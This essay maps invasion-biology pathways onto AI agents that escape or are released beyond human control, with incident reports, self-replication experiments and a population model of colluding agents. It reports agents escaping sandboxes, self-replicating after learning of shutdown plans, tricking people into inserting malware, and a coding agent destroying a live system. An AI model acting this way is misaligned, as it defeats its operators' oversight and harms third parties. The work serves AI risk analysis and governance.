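# Release and escape: invasion pathway categories applied to uncontrolled AI agents

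## The six invasion pathways and what an uncontrolled AI agent is

Invasion biology is the study of species that people have carried, deliberately or by accident, to regions outside their native range. Biologists call such species alien, and usually reserve "invasive" for those that spread and do harm. A species' pathway is the process by which it reaches a new region. Governments care about pathways because stopping a species on its way in tends to cost less than removing it later. A similar question has come up about how an AI agent could end up running where nobody can stop it. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Somebody might launch an agent for that purpose, or one might escape from a test. It is an open question whether the biologists' categories fit software, and answering it requires terms for both species and agents.

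### Three mechanisms and six pathways

The standard scheme comes from *Grasping at the routes of biological invasions* (2008), by the ecologist Philip Hulme and colleagues. It describes three mechanisms by which a species can enter a region. People can import it as a commodity or inside one. It can arrive on a ship, an aircraft or another means of transport, which biologists call a vector. Or it can spread from a neighbouring region where it is also alien. The paper derives six pathways from these mechanisms.

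Specialists working for the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on conservation, later divided the six pathways into 44 subcategories in *Pathways of introduction of invasive species, their prioritization and management* (2014). In *COP 12 Decision XII/17*, also from 2014, the Convention's member states agreed only to consider using the scheme "on a voluntary basis". It is therefore a little strong to say that the Convention adopted it, as biologists commonly do, including Essl, Bacher and colleagues (2015) in *Crossing Frontiers in Tackling Pathways of Biological Invasions*.

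Trade in commodities gives rise to three of the pathways. *Release* means putting a species into the wild on purpose. The European Commission's *Guidance for interpretation of the CBD categories of pathways* (2020), a manual for applying the Convention's scheme, includes the case of European starlings, which a society of enthusiasts released in the United States because it wanted to bring over every bird that Shakespeare mentions. *Escape* means getting out of confinement where people meant to keep the species, as carp did after Americans imported them in the 1970s for fish farming and weed control. A *contaminant* travels unnoticed in or on goods that people are moving deliberately. The red imported fire ant reached the United States in the 1930s in soil that came with farm shipments from South America.

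A *stowaway* travels on the means of transport itself, whatever the cargo. Zebra mussels crossed the Atlantic in ballast water, which ships take on to stay stable, and reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s. *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, by Canavan, Avery and colleagues, gives the histories of the carp, the ant and the mussel. In the last two pathways, the species moves without being carried. In the *corridor* pathway, it moves along infrastructure that joins places that were once separate. One European catalogue attributes 499 species in its records to the Suez Canal. In *unaided spread*, a species that has already reached one region by another pathway moves on to others without new human help. People released the raccoon dog in the European part of the Soviet Union about a century ago, for its fur, and it spread from there into several other countries.

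The European Commission guidance first classifies species by whether people transported them or they moved on their own. Species that moved on their own are divided by whether they used a man-made corridor. Transported species are divided by whether people moved them deliberately and, if so, whether the plan was to release them into the wild or keep them confined. Species transported by accident are contaminants if they have an ecological tie to the goods, such as feeding on them, and stowaways otherwise. Experts who tested this scheme on some 4,000 species agreed about the clear cases but disagreed about species that live on the cargo and can survive without it.

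The pathway categories are often clearer than the evidence for assigning a species to one. A mussel found at the far end of a canal may have arrived on a hull, in ballast water or on its own. Essl and colleagues report that for accidental arrivals, the people who fill in the databases often rely on assumption or on what they know of the species' ecology. Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the introduction pathways of alien species*, checked the scheme against a list of properties that a good classification should have, such as categories that are easy to tell apart. The six main categories have all of those properties but the 44 subcategories have few, which is a reason to borrow only the six.

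### Intention comes in degrees

Hulme and colleagues (2008) placed introductions on a gradient of human intention, from release down to unaided spread, and rejected the simpler split into deliberate and accidental. That split works poorly because an introduction usually involves more than one human act, and people may intend one without intending the next.

Specialists have classified escape as both intentional and unintentional. The Convention on Biological Diversity document counts only release as intentional, because although the importer of an escaped animal meant to bring it in, nobody meant it to get out. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists escape among the intentional pathways, which is equally reasonable if one considers the import. *Alien species pathways to the Galapagos Islands, Ecuador* merges release and escape into one category, "intentional", so that a plant's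 pathway does not depend on its present status, which can change. This suits a historical record, but it loses a distinction that is useful to a regulator, between a party that set out to put the species in the wild and one that undertook to keep it contained.

Hulme and colleagues (2008) also name a responsible party for each pathway, and the choice follows the gradient.

| Pathway | What people intended | Who is responsible |
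|---|---|---|
| Release | To bring the species in and put it in the wild | The applicant for the licence |
| Escape | To bring the species in and keep it confined | The importer |
| Contaminant | To move the goods that carried it | The exporter |
| Stowaway | To move the ship, aircraft or vehicle | The carrier |
| Corridor | To build the canal, tunnel or other link | The infrastructure developer |
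| Unaided spread | Nothing new; an earlier introduction made it possible | The original source |

For contaminants, stowaways and corridors, the responsible party does not intend to move the species and may not know that it exists. But an exporter or carrier does control the goods or vehicle that the species travels with. European rules on maple trees rely on this control. After inspectors linked maples from China to the citrus longhorned beetle, the European Union banned the imports for several years and, as Essl and colleagues describe, required exporters to keep the beetle out of their plants.

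The Convention's version classes "accidental or irresponsible release" as escape. This covers live bait that an angler tips into a lake, a pet that its owner dumps, and mink that animal rights activists free from a fur farm, even though people release these animals deliberately. The European Commission guidance acknowledges that this looks counterintuitive, but explains that the category depends on why people brought the species into the region, which was to keep it. The rule suits regulators of the pet trade or fur farms, who can act on the keeper long before anyone opens a cage. It is less convincing as a way of assigning blame, because it overlooks the person who released the animal on purpose. An employee who deliberately lets an AI agent out of a laboratory would raise the same difficulty.

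At the other end of the gradient, some biologists doubt that people are responsible at all. Gilroy and colleagues argued in 2016 that species that arrive by corridor or unaided should count as native. Hulme, Bacher and colleagues called the proposal unworkable and unwise in *Blurring alien introduction pathways risks losing the focus on invasive species policy* (2017). The Convention's definition is consistent with their view, since it holds that unaided spread can happen only because of an earlier human intervention. That seems right about the cause, but it doesn't settle how far down a chain of spread the original source should remain liable.

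### Arrival, establishment and spread

A pathway explains how a species arrived, but most of what people fear from invasions happens later. Biologists distinguish *introduction*, when a species arrives in a new region, from *establishment*, when it persists and reproduces there without human support, and *spread*, when it moves onward from the places where it arrived. A parrot that escapes through a window in a northern city has been introduced, but the winter will probably kill it. One strong predictor of establishment is *propagule pressure*, which is the number of individuals that arrive and how often they arrive. A hundred parrots arriving each year are more likely to establish a population than one.

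The pathway can change between stages of an invasion. Zebra mussels came to North America in the ballast of ocean-going ships, but they moved between inland lakes on the hulls, anchors and trailers of pleasure boats. Canavan and colleagues call these primary and secondary routes, and they argue that regulators have concentrated on the border and neglected spread within it. Their examples also show that the stages can happen out of order. In 2021 American officials found zebra mussels in decorative balls of algae that dealers had shipped from Ukraine to pet shops across the United States. The shipments had spread the mussels around the country before any of the mussels in them had established a population.

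Keeping the stages apart also helps prevent misreading the statistics. *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity* gives escape as 60% of the known pathways of alien species established in Europe, and stowaways as 8.1%. Those shares cover only species that succeeded, so they reflect both how often each kind of arrival happens and how well the arrivals do afterwards. *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* (2011) provides some evidence on how well plants do after arrival. A larger proportion of deliberately introduced species became naturalised or invasive, but the accidental arrivals that succeeded came to occupy just as wide an area, and contaminants colonised a wider range of semi-natural habitats. Deliberately introduced plants may get a better start because gardeners choose ones that suit the climate and then look after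 them.

### Models, weights and scaffolds

In current AI, a *model* is a large neural network trained on text and other data. Its *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. It becomes an *agent* when somebody puts it inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and a memory and calls it repeatedly, feeding the result of each step into the next.

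*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped human control. It first lists what an agent needs to run: hardware, a model, an orchestration layer (roughly, the loop in the scaffold), memory, connections to outside services and a way to pay for things. These parts can be in different places, and the location of the model's weights matters most.

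Under *hosted access*, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. The customer's scaffold sends each request to the host over the internet, so the host can cut off the scaffold's access to the model by closing the account. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and users no longer have to go through a host. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four set-ups, ranging from agents that run wholly in the cloud to agents that run wholly on their owner's machine. They note that outsiders can see less when more of the agent runs locally. They think the most reliable way to monitor agents is to watch their traffic with the few large companies that host advanced models.

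The split between weights and scaffold also affects what counts as a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica of the agent, including its weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. This strict definition would exclude an agent that copied only its scaffold to a second server and kept sending requests to a hosted model, even though the copy would work until the host cut it off. A looser definition that includes any working copy an agent sets up of itself on another machine covers both cases, provided one checks where the weights are in each case.

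### Three conditions for an uncontrolled agent

An *uncontrolled agent* is a running AI agent that can obtain computing power and that no accountable person or organisation can direct or reliably shut down.

The first condition excludes weights stored on a disk. A published model that nobody has started is more like a packet of seeds than a weed, because it does nothing until somebody supplies a scaffold and a machine to run it on.

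The second condition most closely matches establishment. An agent left on a forgotten server may have no supervisor, but it stops when the bill goes unpaid. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that instead earns enough to cover its own computing, storage and access fees, and so needs no "fixed human sponsor". Stealing login details or the machines themselves would work as well as earning income.

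A lot of alarming behaviour does not meet the third condition. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a routine bug to fix and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which took a service down for 13 hours. Bollinger and colleagues treat this as one pattern of loss of control, since the agent went well beyond what its operators expected. But it was running on its owner's infrastructure, and its owner could turn it off. Using "uncontrolled" for both misbehaving agents like this one and agents that have escaped would blur the comparison with invasions.

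The third condition depends on whether an accountable party can actually stop the agent, not on who is legally responsible for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown. Their actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, even though nobody there still oversees them. An agent that an anonymous criminal could switch off at will is an awkward case. It is uncontrolled under this wording because nobody who answers to a court or a regulator can stop it, although a reader concerned mainly with machines acting against everybody's wishes might prefer to exclude it.

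An agent does not have to copy itself to meet the definition. A single instance that covers its own costs could satisfy all three conditions, while an agent that replicates inside a sealed laboratory satisfies neither the second nor the third. Copying does make the third condition much easier to meet. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) states that once an agent has left its original infrastructure and begun to replicate, "there is no single off switch". The definition also does not require the agent to want anything. It applies equally to an agent that evades its operators and to one whose operators went bankrupt and forgot about it, as long as the agent can keep itself supplied.

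The AI literature already roughly distinguishes two origins for such agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls systems that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". It says that somebody may deploy one to persist on its own, or that an ordinary service agent may escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it, and replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* draws a similar line between agents that people deploy to replicate and agents that do so on their own initiative. Both distinctions resemble release and escape, but neither has a separate category for an agent that travels inside a software package somebody installs for another reason, or for one that moves on from a machine it has already reached. A biologist would treat these as different pathways, with different people to hold responsible.

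## Matching the six pathways to AI agents

Each of the six pathways has a plausible counterpart for AI agents, although some are much closer than others. The general press has already covered escape. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the TIME article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) suggested that an AI escape could happen soon and recommended invasive species as a way to understand the risks. But a regulator who prepared only for escapes would miss an agent that somebody launched on purpose, or one that arrived inside an ordinary software update.

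### A counterpart for each pathway

Species have a native range and AI agents do not, so "arriving in a new region" needs translating. The nearest equivalent is arriving on machines outside the environment that an accountable operator set up for the agent. With that change, the six pathways translate roughly like this:

| Pathway | Counterpart for an AI agent | What carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Somebody launches an agent meant to run without an operator, or publishes a model for anyone to use | The person who launches or publishes it |
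| Escape | An agent gets out of a test or deployment where its operator meant to keep it | Whatever gets it through the barriers |
| Contaminant | An agent, or enough of one to start it again, travels inside software that people install for another reason | The software |
| Stowaway | A copy travels with the machinery for moving data, whatever the data are | A backup system, a disk image, a laptop |
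| Corridor | An agent crosses a link that somebody built between two separate networks | The link |
| Unaided spread | An agent already loose on one machine copies itself to another | The agent's own actions |

The Convention on Biological Diversity lists mostly well-meant projects under release, such as controlling a pest, stabilising dunes or stocking a river for anglers. *Invasion pathways at a crossroad* (2015) gives the example of assisted colonisation, in which conservationists move a species to a place where it should do better. Calling something a release therefore doesn't imply malice. Someone who launches an agent to run on its own may be a criminal, an artist, or a person who thinks a service is more dependable when no company can shut it down.

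The Convention's escape category covers escapes from research facilities as well as from farms, zoos and pet owners. An AI agent could likewise escape from a laboratory's test or a paying customer's deployment. The category also includes farm animals "left under limited control", which is relevant to AI because some critics doubt that operators have confined their agents much.

The distinction between contaminants and stowaways is the hardest to apply to AI agents. A contaminant has an ecological tie to the goods it travels with, and the software equivalent would be an agent that needs the particular software carrying it in order to run. Notes written for one brand of agent have such a tie to an add-on for the same brand, but a copy of an agent has no such tie to a company's backups if it is there only because the backup program copies the whole disk. The Convention's contaminants also include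 species that travel in "habitat material", meaning soil or vegetation. A container image, a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run, is similar, and an agent inside one would arrive with its habitat. The distinction will often blur, since one file can be both cargo and vehicle. It is still worth trying to make, because the publisher of a package can inspect it for contaminants, while only the people who run a backup or delivery system can look for stowaways.

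For corridors, the Convention requires infrastructure "in whose absence spread would not have been possible". Read literally, that covers the whole internet, since hardly any agent could move between machines without it. Nearly every case would then count as a corridor, and nobody in particular would be responsible. It seems more useful to treat the internet like the sea and keep "corridor" for links between networks that were otherwise separate, such as a private connection from a hospital's records system to a supplier. The people who built that link could have chosen not to build it or could have added a filter.

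### Three questions and five cases

Three questions decide most cases:

1. Did somebody deliberately put the thing where it is, or in the place it got out of?
2. If so, did they mean it to be at large, or did they mean to keep it?
3. If nobody put it there deliberately, what carried it?

As with species, the first two questions separate release from escape. When nobody intended the movement, the pathway depends on how the agent travelled: with goods, on a means of transport, through a purpose-built link, or by itself from a machine where it was already loose. Only people's intentions count, so it doesn't matter whether the agent was "trying" to get anywhere.

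The easiest case to classify is a hobbyist who starts an agent, gives it money to pay for its computing and keeps no way of stopping it. This is a release, because the hobbyist started the agent deliberately and meant it to run with nobody in charge. If the hobbyist had kept an off switch and then lost the password, the case would be closer to that of a pet that gets away through carelessness, which the Convention counts as an escape. Neither label predicts whether the agent will last. *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), a report by New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, gives some idea of how often introduced species do. Since 1874 people have introduced at least 321 species to New Zealand to control pests and weeds or to disperse dung, and 75 of the control species have established themselves.

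A test agent that leaves its sandbox has escaped, because the laboratory started it on purpose and meant to keep it in. Outside activity alone doesn't show that an agent has left, since it can send commands to outside machines while every part of it keeps running inside the sandbox. If the scaffold leaves but keeps calling a model that the laboratory hosts, that is also an escape, but the laboratory can end it by refusing the calls.

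A laboratory that publishes a model's weights moves them on purpose and intends them to be at large, so publication counts as release under the rule. But the laboratory has released only a model, not yet an agent. Any agent that someone later builds from the weights needs its own classification.

If a thief copies a laboratory's weights and posts them online, the rule classifies the event as both a release and an escape. It is a release because the thief moved the weights on purpose and wanted everyone to have them, and an escape because the laboratory meant to keep them.

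Last, suppose an agent keeps notes on its task in a memory file, and a developer turns the project into a software package without noticing the file in the folder. Everyone who installs the package also gets the notes. The file is a contaminant because it was moved unintentionally, inside goods that people meant to move. It has no effect unless another agent reads the notes and takes up the task. If a saboteur had planted the file, the pathway would be release, with the package as the vector. If the first agent had put it there, the pathway would still be contaminant, since no person intended it.

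### A virus that took both routes

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus is a good test of the rule, because it entered one country by escape and another by illegal release within two years. *Rabbit calicivirus* (O'Brien and Thomas 1998) gives the Australian history. Scientists first detected the disease in China in 1984, and it then killed millions of rabbits across Asia and Europe. This made the virus attractive as a way to control rabbits in Australia, where they are a serious pest. Researchers brought it into a high-security laboratory in 1991, gave it to 33 other species and found no infection in any of them. In March 1995 they began trials with wild rabbits on Wardang Island, about four kilometres off the coast of South Australia.

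The virus escaped that spring, and Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) links the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September. A few days later, warm weather brought out insects, and the virus spread east in a light westerly wind from the experimental sites to monitoring sites elsewhere in the quarantine area. Carman's *Viral haemorrhagic disease of rabbits and human health* dates the escape from quarantine to September, while O'Brien and Thomas date the crossing to the mainland to October. These are probably two steps of the same escape. Insects most likely carried the virus, although nobody has proved it.

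The authorities carried out their contingency plan for eradicating the virus. By December the disease had crossed into other states, and they gave up because of the area involved and the expected cost, as Carman describes. They still pursued a deliberate release. The government received 472 public submissions, of which 78% supported release and 9% opposed it. Ministers authorised release in September 1996, and officials then released the virus more than 700 times. After that, a dead rabbit in New South Wales might have caught either the escaped virus or the released one.

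The deliberate releases of the virus did not work better than its escape. O'Brien and Thomas report obvious disease at 48% of 785 release sites and no obvious disease at 24%, with the rest unknown. In some dry areas that the virus reached during its first outbreaks, it killed around 90% of the rabbits. O'Brien and Thomas found the virus more effective where less than 300 millimetres of rain fell a year, so climate seems to have mattered more than whether people had released it deliberately.

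On 2 July 1997, New Zealand's Deputy Director-General of Agriculture turned down an application to import the virus. In August, officials confirmed it in rabbits found dead near Cromwell, on the South Island. The Otago Daily Times reported that year that the Ministry of Agriculture believed somebody had illegally imported and released the virus, and that staff were saying privately that eradication would be impossible. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment blames "a person or persons unknown" and dates the import only to the middle of 1997, so the virus may have entered the country shortly before the refusal, when farmers could already guess that the application would be refused. Many otherwise law-abiding farmers then spread the virus themselves.

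Under the rule, this was a release. Biological control is the first item on the Convention's list of releases, and doing it illegally doesn't change the pathway. It does make responsibility harder to assign. Hulme and colleagues hold the licence applicant responsible for a release, but here the applicants had been refused permission, and whoever acted had no licence.

The two failures also differed in kind. A physical barrier failed in Australia, while in New Zealand the weak point was people's willingness to accept a refusal. The Commissioner thought an illegal import had been "highly probable". Policy changes that began in 1979 had left New Zealand farmers paying the whole cost of rabbit control. Ministers had spoken repeatedly of the need for biological controls, and farmers had watched more than six years of research on the virus. Officials had concluded that it did not threaten people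 or other species, and the refusal rested on doubts about how well it would work and who would manage it. The Commissioner observed that biosecurity laws largely have to be "self policing", since they depend on people finding them fair. Seven months after the discovery, New Zealand's *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998* exempted the virus from a section of the country's animal law and validated the 1997 regulations on it.

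By then the virus was in wild rabbits over much of Australia, so the importer would not have needed to steal it from a laboratory. A country that banned a model whose weights were already public elsewhere would be in a similar position. Anyone could bring in a copy, and the ban would stop only people who chose to respect it or expected to be caught.

### Publishing weights is more like selling than freeing

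An open-weight release may be more like a garden centre selling pond plants than like someone releasing a species into the wild, despite the shared word. The plants go into thousands of private ponds, where the buyers mean to keep them, and biologists record any that get into rivers as escapes from cultivation. Similarly, a person who downloads a model usually means to run it on their own machine and under their own control. The publisher has not put an agent at large, so if one built from the model gets loose, it counts as an escape from that person, and if they launch it with no off switch, it counts as their release.

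The publisher still affects the outcome. Publishing weights increases the number of keepers, which creates more chances for an agent to escape and so raises propagule pressure. It also supplies anyone who wants to release an agent deliberately. A laboratory that publishes weights therefore resembles a company that imports and sells a species, and regulators of the pet and plant trades pay attention to such companies.

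Publication is harder to control than the comparison with a sale suggests. A garden centre has a limited stock and can stop selling, but once weights are public, anyone who downloads them can supply others, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and Thomas explain that releasing a biological control agent is irreversible because the organism reproduces and becomes part of the environment. Publishing weights is about as irreversible because people copy them, even though weights on a disk do not reproduce on their own.

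The amount of work left to the buyer also matters. To turn bare weights into a working agent, the buyer must supply a scaffold, a machine, a task and some money. A laboratory could instead publish the weights with a scaffold already configured to earn money and rent servers, so that a single command would start an agent with no operator. The laboratory could not then convincingly claim that it had merely supplied a model. There is no sharp boundary between these two cases. "Release" is accurate for both, as long as one specifies that the laboratory released a model in the first case and very nearly an agent in the second.

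### Theft and whose intention counts

Stolen model weights could count as either a release or an escape, because the rule doesn't specify whose intention counts. For animals, the Convention goes by the keeper's intention, so mink that activists free from a fur farm have escaped. By the same reasoning, stolen weights have escaped too. This usefully directs regulators to the laboratory, which can improve its security, rather than to a thief they may never identify.

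Calling the theft an escape also hides what went wrong. A sandbox is meant to contain an agent running inside it, and it doesn't stop an employee with access to the storage system from copying the weights onto a drive, or an outside hacker from copying them over the network. Calling the theft a release doesn't help either, because licensing doesn't stop someone who never applies for a licence. The case of New Zealand's importer was similar, since the importer acted outside the permit system and a quarantine fence could not have prevented it.

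A better solution is to add theft to the six pathways, defined as deliberate removal without the keeper's permission. What the thief does next gets a separate entry. Posting the weights is a release, and running an agent at home and losing control of it is an escape. A thief might also run the agent under a false name and keep full control of it. That agent still counts as uncontrolled, but the thief has neither released it nor let it escape, so only a theft category would cover the case.

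Theft requires the person to know what they are taking, which matters if an agent uses people to get out. *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that models in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source software project. A maintainer who fell for a trick like that and shipped an agent's code would have moved the agent by accident inside a package they meant to release, so the agent would be a contaminant. If an agent persuaded an employee to smuggle out its weights, and the employee knew what they were, that would be theft.

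### Agents that act and copies that stay behind

The virus did nothing to leave Wardang Island and was probably carried by insects, whereas an agent may find a flaw in its sandbox and use it. The agent's case still belongs in the escape category, because biologists record an escape whether a captive animal dug under the fence or a flood knocked the fence down.

Species and AI agents can differ in how they respond when someone closes a route. If ships treat their ballast water, the mussels in the tanks die rather than switch to another pathway, such as the aquarium trade. An agent that is trying to escape might find one exit closed and try another. Counts of past cases by pathway would then be a poor guide to future ones, because blocking the most common route could shift escapes to other routes. The shares that biologists publish for each pathway also change as trade changes, but not because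 the species respond to the rules. How far this applies to AI depends on how persistently agents search for exits, which is an empirical question.

Another difference is that an agent can escape by copying itself. When a carp gets out of a pond, the pond has one carp fewer, but when an agent copies itself to an outside server, the original may go on running in the sandbox. An operator therefore can't rule out an escape by checking that the original is still there, and shutting it down does not stop the copy. The two also need separate classifications, since one has escaped and the other remains confined. The virus is a closer match than the carp, because the stock in the Australian laboratory was no smaller after the escape. The operator can still study the original to learn how the copy is likely to behave, though this is less useful if the copy has since changed its scaffold or gathered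 new memories.

### Sorting by what the agent does

One alternative to the pathway scheme ignores people's intentions. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) distinguishes four things an AI system might do: break in, break out, escape fully, or infiltrate as an insider. Breaking in means accessing somebody's computer without authorisation, by technical means or by trickery. Sourbut writes that AI systems have already broken in and broken out, and that full escape and infiltration are hypothetical but perhaps near. He deliberately leaves aside why AI systems go rogue. He wants to stop people from talking past each other, and so from overreacting to some events and underreacting to others. Breaking in, for example, belongs with ordinary cybercrime, which already costs the world trillions of dollars a year and which he considers largely manageable.

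The two schemes overlap less than one might expect. According to Transformer, all the incidents that companies and testers had reported by early August 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability, and only the attack on Hugging Face involved breaking out. In the others, agents acted against outside targets while staying where they were. Those agents have no pathway, so a regulator who collected only pathway data would have no record of them. Insider infiltration may be similar. If it means an agent that does harm from a trusted position within an organisation, the organisation let it in on purpose and knows where it is.

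Sourbut's types have the opposite gap. The hobbyist's agent has broken neither in nor out, since nobody confined it. Suppose it spreads to other machines, and an agent that escaped from a laboratory's test does the same. Someone trying to remove the two agents would face much the same job and would be well served by a description of their behaviour. Someone deciding whom to fine, or which rule to write, would need to know that the hobbyist launched the first agent and a laboratory failed to contain the second. An incident report could easily record both an agent's behaviour and how it was released or escaped.

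Some critics reject the term "rogue agents" altogether. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that it lets companies avoid responsibility. He discusses OpenAI agents that got into outside databases, including Australian and American government ones, and notes that OpenAI does not appear to have restricted them from doing so. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, also criticizes human carelessness, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to give a scaffold powerful hacking tools and let it run for days with nobody watching.

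Their objection also applies to "escape", because the word implies that there was some containment. Biologists have met this problem with livestock. When a farmer lets animals roam with hardly any fencing and loses some, the Convention's list classes the loss as an escape, and Hulme and colleagues would hold the importer responsible. So calling a loss an escape doesn't excuse the keeper. The term also applies whether or not an AI system can have intentions, and Higgins denies that it can.

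Escape requires that the keeper meant to contain what got out, and an operator has an obvious reason to claim this afterwards. If a company gave an agent hacking tools, an open internet connection and no supervision, the lack of containment may be better evidence of the company's intentions than anything it says later, and the case is closer to release.

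## Models and experiments on whether a loose agent can copy itself and persist

An AI agent that gets loose may not last, because it may run out of money or somebody may find it and switch it off. The route it took could affect its chances, since some routes deliver far more agents than others and some deliver agents that are better equipped to copy themselves. Researchers have mostly used mathematical models to study the effect of the number of agents, and experiments to study copying.

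### How much the number of arrivals matters

In a simple model of propagule pressure, each of N arrivals has the same chance p of founding a lasting population, independently of the others. The chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each copy of an agent that escapes from a laboratory has a one in ten thousand chance of establishing itself (p = 0.0001), and 700 copies escape, the chance that at least one establishes itself is about 7%. If people install an open model on 100,000 machines, and each installation has the same chance of giving rise to an established agent, the overall chance is over 99.99%. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured p for AI agents, and it probably differs between the two routes.

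The 7% is probably too high, because escaped copies are not independent. They have the same weights and usually the same scaffold, they escaped the same way, and the same security team is looking for all of them. Once a cloud company learns to recognise one copy, it can find the others. If all 700 succeeded or failed together, the chance that any lasted would be 0.01%, the same as for a single copy. For an intermediate case, suppose there is a 1% chance that conditions outside suit the agent. If they do, each copy has an independent 1% chance of lasting, and if they don't, no copy lasts. The average p is still 0.0001, but the chance that at least one of the 700 lasts drops to about 1%, and adding more copies hardly raises it.

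Installations of an open model are more varied, since they have different owners, machines and scaffolds. But most are like plants in private ponds, which count as arrivals only if they get out or somebody lets them out. If one installation in a thousand produced a loose agent, 100,000 installations would produce 100 arrivals. With p = 0.0001 for each arrival, the chance of establishment would be about 1%, lower than the 7% for the escape. The formula can't show which route is more likely to lead to establishment without an estimate of how often owners lose control of their agents or deliberately launch uncontrolled ones.

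### A population threshold for agents that work together

Arrivals might also help one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of misaligned agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. They start with agents that work alone:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here N is the number of agents and τ is the length of one round of attempts. In each round, an agent succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. The population also loses a fraction μ of its members each round, as budgets run out, stolen credentials expire or defenders shut agents down. Whatever its size, the population grows if κq is greater than μ and shrinks if κq is less than μ. If κq is less than μ, ten thousand agents will die out just as ten would, although it takes longer.

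In the second version, all the agents work on one joint attempt per round, and the chance of success P(N) rises with their number:

τ dN/dt = N[κP(N) − μ]

P(N) = 1 − (1 − P₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

P₀ is the success rate that testers measured with N₀ agents, and β is the "collaboration gain". Crawley and Tanaka derive the second formula by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work by a constant factor and resolves a constant share of the remaining failures. If the agents divide up the branches and pool what they find, N agents do N times the work of one, so the failure rate falls as a power of N.

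The population breaks even when P(N) equals μ/κ. That gives a critical size:

N_crit = N₀ [(1 − P₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

The population of agents declines below a threshold size and grows above it, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

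In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time, when they would need 20% to break even. With β = 0.035, doubling the number of agents reduces the failure rate by only about 2.4%, but that is enough to put the break-even threshold at about 463 agents. After watching the small population shrink, the laboratory might wrongly conclude that larger ones were safe. Halving β raises the threshold to roughly 13,400 agents, and doubling β lowers it to about 86, so any forecast would need a good measurement of β. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a toy theory rather than a source of predictions.

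Two of its assumptions seem especially doubtful. The first is that a joint success adds agents in proportion to the whole population. This would make sense if the agents had found a flaw in a large cloud service that they could all exploit at once. But if each success opened up one server with room for a few agents, the population would level off. The second is that the loss rate stays constant as the population grows. A thousand agents probably attract more attention than ten, so Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ depend on N.

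There isn't much data on how well large teams of agents do. The paper cites work in which agents' success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for teams on hacking-related tasks stop at 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend "population pacing", which means gradually increasing the number of agents in a controlled environment and measuring at each step how their hacking ability changes. They would repeat this for every new generation of models, because more capable agents have a lower threshold.

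The threshold also reverses the earlier comparison between routes, because it applies to agents that work together. Installations belonging to 100,000 strangers count as 100,000 separate populations of one, each far too small to grow. But 700 agents that escaped together and kept a shared message board would exceed the example's threshold of 463. A laboratory that runs large, coordinated teams could therefore pose more risk of establishment through a single escape than a widely used open model does through scattered accidents. The exception would be someone deliberately using the open model to launch a coordinated team.

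### Replication tests in 2025

Both models assume that an agent can copy itself. Several groups tested this in 2025, but newer AI models have long since surpassed the ones they used, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The test designs still matter because they differ in whether researchers told the agent to copy itself and whether it could access its own weights.

An agent built on a hosted model normally can't reach the model's weights because they stay on the developer's servers. To copy itself fully, it would first have to get them out. An agent built on an open-weight model often has the weights on the machine where it is running, or can download them.

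Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, left hosted models out for this reason. The team at Fudan University in Shanghai built agents from 32 open-weight models and told each one to copy itself to a second machine, giving it the login details but no instructions on how to do it. A trial counted as a success only if both the model and its scaffold were running on the new machine and answering requests. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded in seven. One successful model had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer.

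Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to replicate more often (correlation 0.69). Replication thus seems to have depended mostly on ordinary computer skills, since the agents had to find and install missing software and recover from their own errors. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent that was working on something else learned of a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. These cases show that the behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is.

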